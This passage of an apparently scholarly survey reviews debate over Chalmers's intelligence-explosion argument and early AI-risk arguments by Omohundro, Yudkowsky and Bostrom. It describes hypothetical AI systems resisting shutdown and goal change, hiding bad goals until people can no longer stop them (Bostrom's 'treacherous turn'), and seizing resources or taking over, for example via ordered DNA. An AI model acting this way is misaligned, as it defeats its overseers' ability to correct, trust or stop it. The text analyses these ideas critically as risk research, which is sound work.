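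The other useful detail is timing. Call an evolutionary step "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, or a fifth of the total. Among planets where intelligence does evolve after n hard steps, the share on which it arrives at least that early is

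0.8ⁿ

With seven hard steps this is 21 percent, so Earth would be slightly early but unremarkable. With twenty it is about 1 percent, and with a hundred it is two in ten billion. Earth's history therefore probably didn't include hundreds of hard steps, though it could include a few, however improbable each one was. The same model implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

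Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. They estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a billion years of that neural activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the day performed 10¹⁶. Computers had been getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would multiply their power by about 10¹⁵, enough to reach only the bottom of the range. Engineers could leave out a lot of waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

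They conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. Chalmers largely agrees, but because of this problem and Plotnitsky's, he gives evolution a secondary role and relies mainly on brain emulation to support the first premise. He says one sound argument is enough. The drawback, which he doesn't mention here, is that emulation is the route that helps least with the next premise.

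### Are there limits to what computers can create?

Bringsjord argues from the theory of computation, which sorts systems into classes by what they can solve in principle, given unlimited time. Systems in the class he calls M₂ can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. Systems in M₃ can do more. His main argument is that no M₂ system can create an M₃ system, so AI that starts in M₂ will never reach AI++. He adds that people are in M₃ while AI is restricted to M₂, in which case AI can't even reach the human level.

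Chalmers's reply to Bringsjord's main argument is that a computational class is not a level of intelligence. If people are in M₂, so are mice and apes, and so was Einstein. The class covers an enormous range of intelligence, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of it. Chalmers also thinks an M₂ machine might create an M₃ machine. The theory covers only what a system can do with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A machine that could manipulate the physical world might send out ordinary instructions that set off a noncomputational process in nature, and so assemble the M₃ machine.

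Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people are in M₃, and he rejects the arguments from Gödel's theorem that Bringsjord has used elsewhere. Even if people were in M₃, Chalmers's answer to Penrose would apply, since engineers could try to use the same natural processes.

The point about classes seems decisive. A machine could be far better than any person at science or war while solving only problems that a very slow ordinary computer could eventually solve.

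### Is the conclusion too weak, or too strong?

The economist Robin Hanson accepted the premises but complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He thought ordinary growth would produce superintelligence anyway. Average IQ scores in rich countries had risen by about three points a decade for a century. He also considered the growing abilities of civilisation as a whole more important than any individual's intelligence.

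Chalmers replies that Hanson overlooks how long this would take. Three IQ points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but falls far short of the gap between a human and a mouse. Hanson suggested that growth might speed up enough to close that gap, but Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument for this.

Hanson's commentary argues for a route to superintelligence that doesn't depend on Good's idea of machines designing better machines. The human population doubled about every hundred thousand years when people foraged and about every thousand years once they farmed. In the industrial era, the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. If a new era sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy would double every few months, and Hanson's pattern suggests that such an era would start within a century or so. At one doubling every three months,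 the economy would grow a thousandfold in two and a half years. The evidence is thin, since it consists of two past transitions, but someone who refuted Good's idea would still have to answer Hanson's argument.

Two enthusiasts also gave their own reasons to expect AI. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics require the universe to end in a collapse that only AI could survive and steer. Chalmers expects most physicists to dispute this, and notes that such an AI might not have to be more intelligent than a person. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said that his "Gödel machines", a design for self-improving programs, were already well on the way. Chalmers observes that building them lagged far behind the theory.

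The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent most of his commentary on consciousness. According to Chalmers, Dennett's one concrete objection to the argument is that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously.

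In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little." Borrowing Bostrom's simulation argument, he argues that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and the resulting superintelligent beings will have created so many simulated people that we are probably among them. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. Chalmers thinks superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards. Simulations that nobody watches pose little danger to their creators, who would therefore have no need to stop ours.

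Prinz adds that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may wipe us out first. Chalmers accepts this as a possibility, since he predicts only what will happen absent defeaters. That qualification protects his argument, but if Prinz were right that disaster is nearly certain, we could learn very little about the future from its conclusion.

### How many wrote about catastrophe?

Three commentaries were mainly about managing the outcome. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would delay a singularity until people understood how to bring one about safely, or prevent it permanently. Chalmers worries that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have an ordinary system one level more intelligent. A worldwide project with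 far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but he doubts that governments could coordinate one, and a single breakaway project could undermine the effort.

Roman Yampolskiy, also an AI researcher, analysed ways to confine an AI. He thought people should never release it, even with reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers isn't sure he agrees. He thinks somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and he would rather the first one were benign.

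Hanson saw nothing new in the problem, since older generations have always worried that younger ones will neglect them or abandon their values. People in market economies deal with this by saving for retirement and attaching conditions to bequests. He proposed strong legal enforcement of such contracts, and expected our descendants to respect them because breaking some would endanger all the rest. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer an AI+, or that it would have much reason to respect human law, and mentioned what happened to indigenous societies when more powerful ones invaded. Contracts would help only if the machines already had suitable values, and Hanson had hoped to avoid the problem of giving them such values.

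Goertzel and Yampolskiy treat very intelligent machines as a distinctive danger. Prinz has "doom" in his title, but the doom he describes comes from the beings simulating us or from ordinary disasters. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan grants that any AI that posed an existential risk would be a serious concern, then moves on to describe a machine that has outgrown the philosophical division between mind and world. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important to discuss, and Dennett thought the same of our dependence on the Internet.

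Neither Chalmers nor Awret describes a commentary that sets out or attacks premises leading from superintelligence to extinction. This is hardly the commentators' fault, since the article they were discussing contained no such premises. The seven full sceptics were therefore rejecting a forecast about what machines will be able to do, and their objections don't show how dangerous a less capable machine might be.

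### The neglected thesis

One of the responses Chalmers found most interesting came from outside the symposium, from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. Chalmers turns it into a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion."

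Teachers have trained other teachers for thousands of years without causing an explosion in teaching ability. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if one is better than the other, the difference must lie in the premises. Chalmers says it is far from clear that we can produce a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. The limits of the human brain would also eventually cause diminishing returns. He thinks a defender of the intelligence explosion can argue that designing AI is different. One difference is that a designer can give a machine more hardware, while a teacher can't give a pupil a bigger brain. But more hardware doesn't guarantee proportionate gains, and the parody shows that people can train others in a skill without causing an explosion in that skill.

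McDermott came closest to attacking the proportionality thesis, the assumption that is supposed to be decisive. His first objection, as Chalmers quotes it, is that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit." After a misunderstanding, the journal printed a faulty draft of his paper, *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers* (McDermott 2012), and he put a corrected version on his own website.

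Chalmers says McDermott overlooked a definition, which requires each new machine in the series to be ahead of the last by at least δ, so the gains can't shrink toward zero. He is right about the definition, but it doesn't answer the objection. Suppose δ is 10 percent and the second machine is only 5 percent better than the first. Then it doesn't qualify as the next member of the series, and the premise that there will always be a next member is false. That makes the argument unsound, which is the word McDermott used. If gains do shrink in this way, the proportionality thesis is false.

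McDermott needed a reason to think that they would shrink. He offered several reasons to doubt that any method of building AI can be extended without limit. According to Awret, he examined both software and hardware, and argued that hardware breakthroughs are too discontinuous and unpredictable to rely on. He also gave a mathematical argument, which defined an extendible method as one that keeps producing programs that can quickly solve larger and larger NP-complete problems. These problems, which include many scheduling puzzles, have answers that are easy to check but apparently very hard to find. If there is no quick way to solve them, as most computer scientists believed, no method is extendible in McDermott's sense.

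The researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, replied that it requires only that machines vastly outperform people, and that people can't solve these problems quickly either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed.

Still, the mathematics suggests how proportionality could fail. If every item added to a puzzle doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. Designing minds might be similar, with each increase in ability yielding a smaller gain than the one before. McDermott's argument doesn't show this, because it is about the problems a machine can solve, not how a designer's intelligence affects what it designs.

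Chalmers also replies that McDermott applied extendible methods to the wrong step of the argument. They support the step from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. For the step to AI++, he expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods. If intelligence did have a ceiling not far above us, he says, speed and numbers could make up for it. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which would mean thinking about 160 million times as fast. He calls this "something quite close to a singularity", and it may well be, though much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building factories and running experiments, which faster thinking would not have sped up as much.

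Aleksander may also have touched on the proportionality thesis. According to Awret, he argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design, which directly contradicts it. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander doesn't mention this argument and deals only with self-knowledge and how far AI still has to go.

Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument's success might depend largely on it. McDermott is a partial exception. He saw that shrinking gains would stop the series, but he mostly discussed whether methods can be extended, and never asked how much better a designer has to be to produce a better design. Thorstad later attacked the thesis directly.

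## What did AI risk researchers argue up to 2014, and did they need an explosion?

While the commentators debated whether superintelligence would ever exist, a small group of researchers, most of them outside philosophy departments, wrote about why it might be dangerous. Many worked at or with the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion, so the critics did not invent the connection between AI risk and an explosion.

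An explosion can support an argument for catastrophe in several ways, though. It can explain how a machine becomes capable enough to overpower people, why people wouldn't have time to correct a mistake, and how one system gets so far ahead that no rival can restrain it. If an explosion is unlikely, an argument that relies on one for any of these steps holds only if something else can explain the same step.

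### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. The "drives" of the title are tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose goal is to play chess. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, gives the argument roughly as follows:

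1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and it can foresee how those actions will affect its own future.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with better algorithms, more energy and more matter.
3. Almost any goal is harder to achieve if somebody switches the system off or gives it a different goal.
4. So, unless its designers prevent it, the system will try to improve itself, gather resources, stay switched on and keep its goal.

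The robot resists being unplugged for the same reason as Bostrom's sand-counting AI, and it takes other people's resources because its goal gives those people no weight. Omohundro also considered whether the robot would instead cheat by increasing the number in its memory that records how many games it has won. He thought it might if the designers had written the goal as making that number large, but cheating wouldn't help if the goal was to win actual games.

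Self-improvement is one of the drives, but it also helps explain why a system would pursue its goals consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Competitors push people and animals to correct such inconsistencies, but only the ones being exploited. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for every such weakness in itself. It would therefore come close to the rational agent of economic theory, which assigns a number to how desirable each outcome is and maximizes the expected value. An AI that couldn't rewrite itself might stay inconsistent, and so might be less single-minded.

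The argument doesn't depend on how fast the system improves. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced the case for self-protection to a short argument: if you want to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, you should try not to be turned off. That version doesn't mention self-improvement or explain how the robot would stop anyone from reaching the plug. In his talk, Omohundro limited his claims to "sufficiently powerful" systems, which need not come from an intelligence explosion.

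Omohundro thought it was hopeless to forbid machines to improve themselves, because a machine with a reason to do so would treat any barrier as another problem to solve. It might build a separate program to do the forbidden work. But he also noted that a change that subtly altered the machine's goals would be very bad by its present goals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib, argues that the incentives are more complicated than the classic accounts assume. If a machine can't tell whether an improved version would keep its goals, it has much the same reason to hesitate as people do. This would make an explosion less likely, but it wouldn't give the machine a reason to accept being switched off.

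### Yudkowsky and the first mover

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, relied much more on a sudden rise. The chapter appeared in an Oxford book on global catastrophes, and its opening, already present in Yudkowsky's draft (2006), warns that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Its main argument for catastrophe has four premises:

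1. Some AI will cross a threshold after which its power grows very quickly.
2. It will do so far enough ahead of any rival that neither people nor other machines can stop it.
3. Unless its designers manage to make it "Friendly", meaning that it reliably acts for people's benefit, its goals will give no weight to human survival.
4. It will rearrange the matter around it to suit its goals, including the matter that people are made of.

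The explosion supports the first two premises by supplying the capability, leaving people no time to respond and putting one machine in charge. The other two premises are about what the machine will do with its power.

Yudkowsky illustrated the speed with a scenario in which an AI learns to predict how proteins fold. It orders custom DNA from laboratories by mail, gets proteins made from it, and uses them to build molecular machines that can build better ones. He imagined this taking about a week. A machine thinking a million times as fast as a person would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that week. He said that this was only a scenario he had thought of, and that a real superintelligence might find a better way.

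Since then, the AI program AlphaFold has learned to predict the structures of most proteins, so this step didn't require superintelligence. Building a molecular factory is much harder, and laboratory experiments would still take time. A machine that people had improved gradually over decades might also be able to carry out the plan. But by then other machines of similar ability would probably exist, and people might have used some of them for defence.

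Yudkowsky argued that if no single AI could do catastrophic damage, people could rely on what he called a majoritarian strategy, in which it is enough for most AIs to be Friendly. Researchers could learn from each other's successes, and laws could require them to report their safety methods. But if the first AI past the threshold determines the outcome, that AI has to be Friendly. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but admitted that he couldn't calculate this from any confirmed theory.

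He therefore also argued from the consequences of being wrong. A plan made for slow-growing AIs fails catastrophically if AI makes a sharp jump, whereas technical work to prepare for a jump is still useful if AI grows slowly. Like Chalmers's point about a 1 percent chance, this supports preparing for an explosion even if one is improbable, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

Yudkowsky also described a case in which one bad AI could destroy humanity and no good AI could prevent people from building it. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs comes up. He thought such a balance of abilities was unlikely, but if it held and people kept building new AIs, they would be doomed even without an explosion.

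Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon brought much of this material together in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recommends their paper as a compact survey. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will produce vastly superhuman AI. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits.

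As stated, the third claim covers only explosions, so anyone who rejects the second can set it aside. But Muehlhauser and Salamon also drew on Omohundro's drives and listed advantages that machines would have over people, including more computing power, faster communication and the ability to copy themselves. Both points would still apply to machines that improved slowly.

### How much does reinvested thinking return?

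*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI published in April 2013, addresses the question that the symposium neglected. In its announcement (2013), MIRI described the paper as explaining an open problem in the institute's research. Yudkowsky quotes Chalmers's description of the proportionality thesis as the key issue, then asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a machine improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve its thinking again.

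He illustrates the question with the first human-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, so it had grown about sixteen-thousandfold when he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

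Chalmers's example of diminishing returns can be described in the same way. If each improvement leads to another half as large, k is 0.5, and one unit of improvement produces this much in total:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 1/(1 − k) = 2

If k is 0.9, the total is 10. The total has no limit once k reaches 1. A k of 1 corresponds to Chalmers's case, where every generation gains the same 10 percent.

Timing also mattered in the reactor. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, after some of the products of the first splitting had broken down. Without them, k was below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did. Yudkowsky worries about AI that could improve without a similar delay, because it can rewrite its own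 software or rent more servers and doesn't have to wait for somebody to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky describes three views about k. In the first, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in performance takes many times more computing power than the last, so work w yields an improvement of only log(w). Reinvesting that improvement hardly helps. If w is 1,000, its natural logarithm is 6.908. Adding this to 1,000 and taking the logarithm again gives 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

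On the second view, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. No single AI contributes much compared with billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. The two had argued about rapid self-improvement in 2008, in exchanges collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Even in this slower scenario, the economy could double in a month to a year, but people would have some chance to react.

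Yudkowsky thinks k is well above 1. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Later inventions such as farming and science made people more productive, but they could not use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expects its growth to be much faster than ours.

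The evolutionary record is some evidence against the fizzle, since it suggests that gains did not become drastically harder on the way to the human level. But the proportionality thesis is about what happens above that level. Yudkowsky calls his own summary "incredibly oversimplified". He also cites evidence from chess that points the other way, where ever larger multiples of computing power produce only steady gains in a program's rating. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware. He did not claim to have settled the value of k, and he asked each side to write down its assumptions as a curve so that others could check them against history.

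His paper also explains how the growth question fits into the case for danger. He says discussion of AI preferences revolves around four theses. One is that an AI can improve itself very quickly by human standards. The others are the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, and the claim that human values are too detailed for any simple instruction, such as "just make humans happy", to capture.

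Yudkowsky argues that if an AI rapidly improves itself, people probably can't rely on noticing that it is misbehaving and restraining it, and the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI may determine the future. Without rapid self-improvement, the other three theses still imply that a capable AI with badly chosen preferences would compete with people for resources. But people might have time to correct it, and other AIs might keep it in check.

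He didn't think an explosion had to be bad, either. He believed that people could in principle build a Friendly AI, though with difficulty, and that high returns would mainly make the outcome depend more on what people did beforehand.

### Bostrom's rate equation

Bostrom (2014), in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, the fourth chapter of the book *Superintelligence*, gave the growth question a simple formula. He used "takeoff" for the period between the first machine that matches an individual human and one far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The speed depends on two quantities:

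rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom says the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure the two quantities. It still separates two questions that Chalmers's argument combines. More intelligent machines will supply more design effort, but improvements may get harder to find.

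At first, human engineers supply most of the effort. The "crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the machine starts to contribute more than everyone else. His worked example begins before the crossover. Outside effort is constant, and the machine's intelligence doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in computing. For intelligence to grow exponentially under constant effort, recalcitrance must fall in proportion to 1/I, where I is the machine's intelligence. Bostrom then supposes that recalcitrance keeps falling in this way while the machine adds its own effort.

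If I equals 1 at the crossover and t is the number of months since then, the equation is

dI/dt = cI(1 + I), with c = ln 2 / 18 ≈ 0.0385 per month

The 1 in the brackets is the outside effort and the I beside it is the machine's own. The solution is

I = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

Intelligence reaches 2 after 7.5 months, as in the book. It reaches about 25 after 17 months and 1,000 after 17.97 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months, when the denominator is zero. The book's figure of 17.9 months for the thousandfold increase is slightly too early, since the formula gives only about 260 at that point. This error doesn't affect Bostrom's argument.

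His assumption about recalcitrance matters much more. Suppose that everything is the same up to the crossover, but that recalcitrance then stops falling, or starts to rise in proportion to intelligence:

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling, in proportion to 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
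| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

In every row, the machine devotes all its intelligence to improving itself, and the first doubling takes between seven and sixteen months. The feedback alone therefore doesn't produce an explosion in any useful sense. Knowing how long the first doubling took would not tell us much about how long a thousandfold increase would take. Bostrom says his example is only an illustration, and he claims only that the feedback tends to speed up a takeoff.

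Ord later added that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. Bostrom's equation doesn't include the time a round takes.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. Programmers might lack one crucial insight, and finding it might take the machine from well below human ability to well above it. A machine that learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. There might also be enough spare hardware to run vast numbers of copies, which could make a machine much more capable without anyone improving its design.

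A machine can make most of these gains only once. Reading a library helps a machine that hasn't read it yet, but developers now train language models on huge amounts of text from the start, so much of this gain comes before the human level. Bostrom estimated that someone with a million dollars could run a program thousands of times over if it fitted on a personal computer, but he recognized that scaling up a program that needed a supercomputer would be far more expensive. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he didn't rule out the latter. Thorstad later argued that this evidence doesn't support such rapid growth.

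### From takeoff to catastrophe

The rest of Bostrom's case can be put in five steps:

1. The takeoff will probably be fast or moderate.
2. One project will therefore probably gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world.
3. By the orthogonality thesis, we can't assume that the resulting superintelligence will care about people.
4. By instrumental convergence, it will probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats to its goals.
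5. People are made of useful matter and depend on other resources to live, so the outcome could easily be human extinction.

Bostrom got from the first step to the second by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the fission bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The runner-up was about four months behind or less in three cases, and about three to five years behind in the other three. If a takeoff lasts days, even a one-month lead means the first project finishes before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

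A moderate takeoff might or might not let one project dominate. Bostrom imagines one that takes a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. If one project starts six months ahead of its rival, it reaches superintelligence at month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The leader could use those three months to disable its rival. The lead matters so much because growth is concentrated at the end. With steadier growth over the same year, the rival would be about halfway to superintelligence when the leader finished.

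A lead in intelligence also has to give the machine power over the physical world. The United States had the fission bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and did not take over the world in that time. Bostrom would say that a superintelligence has far more options than a government with a few bombs, including copying itself and working with perfectly loyal parts. That is plausible for a machine far more intelligent than all of humanity, but less plausible for one only somewhat ahead.

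The explosion therefore matters mainly in the first two steps, as the source of the AI's capability and dominance. It also leaves no time to correct mistakes. Bostrom himself says that in a slow takeoff, people could try one approach after another, train experts, negotiate treaties and replace early safety measures with better ones. In a fast takeoff, their fate would depend on preparations they had already made.

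More time might not be enough, however. Later in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak because it understands that people would otherwise change it or switch it off. It acts on its real goals only once people can no longer stop it. Years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence of good goals. This argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, but it does require a machine that understands its situation and can hide its intentions. It also assumes that people can't detect the deception in other ways, such as by examining the machine's internal workings, and a slow takeoff would give them longer to learn how.

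If the first step fails, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are unaffected, but Bostrom loses his main reason to expect a single AI to dominate. He discusses that possibility in a chapter on "multipolar" outcomes, in which many machines or their owners share power. Competition from digital workers that anyone can copy cheaply could push wages below what people need to live on, leaving them dependent on savings, property or charity. One of the competing powers might also gain a decisive advantage after the transition to superintelligence.

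## Did academic philosophy adopt the 2010 argument as its model of the case for AI risk?

After 2014, a philosopher assessing the danger from AI could start from Bostrom's book or from Chalmers's numbered premises, which are much easier to work with. One might therefore suspect that philosophers adopted the premises as their model of the whole case for AI risk, even though Chalmers had left the danger out of his argument.

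A later author could borrow Chalmers's premise-and-conclusion form, adopt his focus on an intelligence explosion, or cite his article. The form is weak evidence of his influence, because philosophers routinely number their premises. An author uses his argument as a model of the case for AI risk only if they treat an intelligence explosion as one of that case's premises.

### The sceptics of 2012

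Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, collected essays by computer scientists, philosophers, economists and futurists. Their introduction sets out an "Argument from Acceleration":

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to think it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, it will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
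4. So this transformation will probably happen.

This argument has numbered steps, but it differs from Chalmers's because it extends past trends in computing and economics into the future, as Kurzweil does, and doesn't involve machines that design better machines. The futurist Theodore Modis objects in the same volume that progress which seems to accelerate always levels off. If he is right, the second step is false, but Good's reasoning never relied on past trends. The introduction also describes two very different scenarios that people call a singularity. One is an intelligence explosion, and in the other, people enhance themselves until they become a new kind of being. The introduction mentions Chalmers's article only in passing.

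The book keeps most of its sceptics in a separate part, with chapters such as "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". Another part contains Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's chapters on the values of very intelligent machines. But the editors printed short replies after most chapters, and the philosopher Colin Allen replied to Yudkowsky's. So at least some academics were responding to arguments about machines' values in 2012.

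Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticising AI since the 1960s, cited Chalmers in an article of the same year. He borrowed the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's idea of the "first step fallacy", the mistake of treating limited early success as evidence of eventual success. Climbing a hill, for example, is no reason to think that you will reach the sky if you keep going. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe that researchers were making any progress towards AI, and he thought that excitement about the singularity came from a wish to escape death by turning into information. He was disputing Chalmers's first premise. His targets were people who long for a singularity, and he didn't discuss the arguments of people who fear one.

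*The Singularity: Overview and Framework*, a December 2012 post on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, praises Chalmers's article but complains that it doesn't bring out why a singularity might threaten humanity's existence. The post divides the case for danger into three theses: there will be an intelligence explosion, the resulting machines will probably be unfriendly, and people can't avoid creating them. It adds that the first thesis may be stronger than necessary, since many of the bad consequences would also follow from AI+. The blogger put the chance of AI+ at about 75 percent but couldn't estimate the chance of an explosion.

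### Müller and Cannon's two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct what they call the standard argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call the first premise the "singularity claim", attribute it to Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and introduce it with Good's passage about the ultraintelligent machine. But the premise doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and would be just as true if engineers took a century to build the superintelligence.

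Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, a machine needs general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. People with general intelligence can also ask whether a goal is worth having, and change it. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

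Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, they argue, it would have to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it can't win if someone switches it off. They ask why a machine that can think of these things would never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

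The natural reply is that a machine might consider whether winning matters and carry on anyway. Working out that a bribe would help it win is different from asking that question, and it could understand that people value other things without valuing them itself. Müller and Cannon discuss a machine that has moral insight but no moral motivation. They regard this as a further assumption that needs a defence, and note that anyone who adopts it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That is a fair criticism of the argument's structure, but the danger remains if the assumption is true.

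Müller and Cannon's evidence that intelligent beings reflect on their goals is that humans sometimes do. The risk would be removed only if superintelligent machines did so reliably and ended up with goals that are good for us. Müller and Cannon themselves suggest that such a machine might conclude that human extinction is the ethically best outcome.

The reconstruction also leaves out instrumental convergence, which Bostrom included. Without it, the two premises show that a superintelligence could have harmful goals, but they don't explain why so many different goals would lead it to harm people. Müller and Cannon do discuss instrumental convergence, but only to argue that a machine capable of instrumental reasoning could also reflect on its goals.

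Müller and Cannon do accept that a highly capable machine with purely instrumental intelligence could cause very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

### If human-level AI is impossible

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. They say that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system in a way that lets it run on a computer. In *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Smith (2022) names Chalmers and Bostrom among the philosophers the book discusses at some length. He thinks its arguments also show that we need not fear AI becoming an immortal dictator.

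If they are right, there will be no explosion, because no human-level machine will exist to start one. But their argument is much stronger against brain emulation than against other methods. Chalmers also expected machine learning to produce AI, and a learning system doesn't have to contain a model of a brain. A machine also doesn't have to equal human intelligence in every respect to be dangerous.

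Landgrebe and Smith also reply to Bostrom that a machine has no will and therefore can't have an evil one. But Bostrom's sand-counting AI only has to choose actions that get more sand counted, and it doesn't have to be evil to do that. If Landgrebe and Smith could show that no machine will ever choose actions this way, they would refute a premise that the case for danger needs.

They returned to the subject in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which answers two objections to their thesis. The first is that brains are physical systems, so a computer should in principle be able to do whatever a brain does. They reply that this establishes nothing. The second is that language models keep scoring higher on standard tests. They reply that recent audits of the tests' methods seriously undermine this evidence. But bad tests would show only that people have measured current systems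 badly, and the claim that human-level AI is impossible would still need its own proof.

### Power-seeking as a separate argument

A survey for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates the danger from the explosion. It presents two arguments. The main one, which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, answers four questions:

1. Why would AI systems seek power? Because power helps with almost any goal, which is the idea of instrumental convergence.
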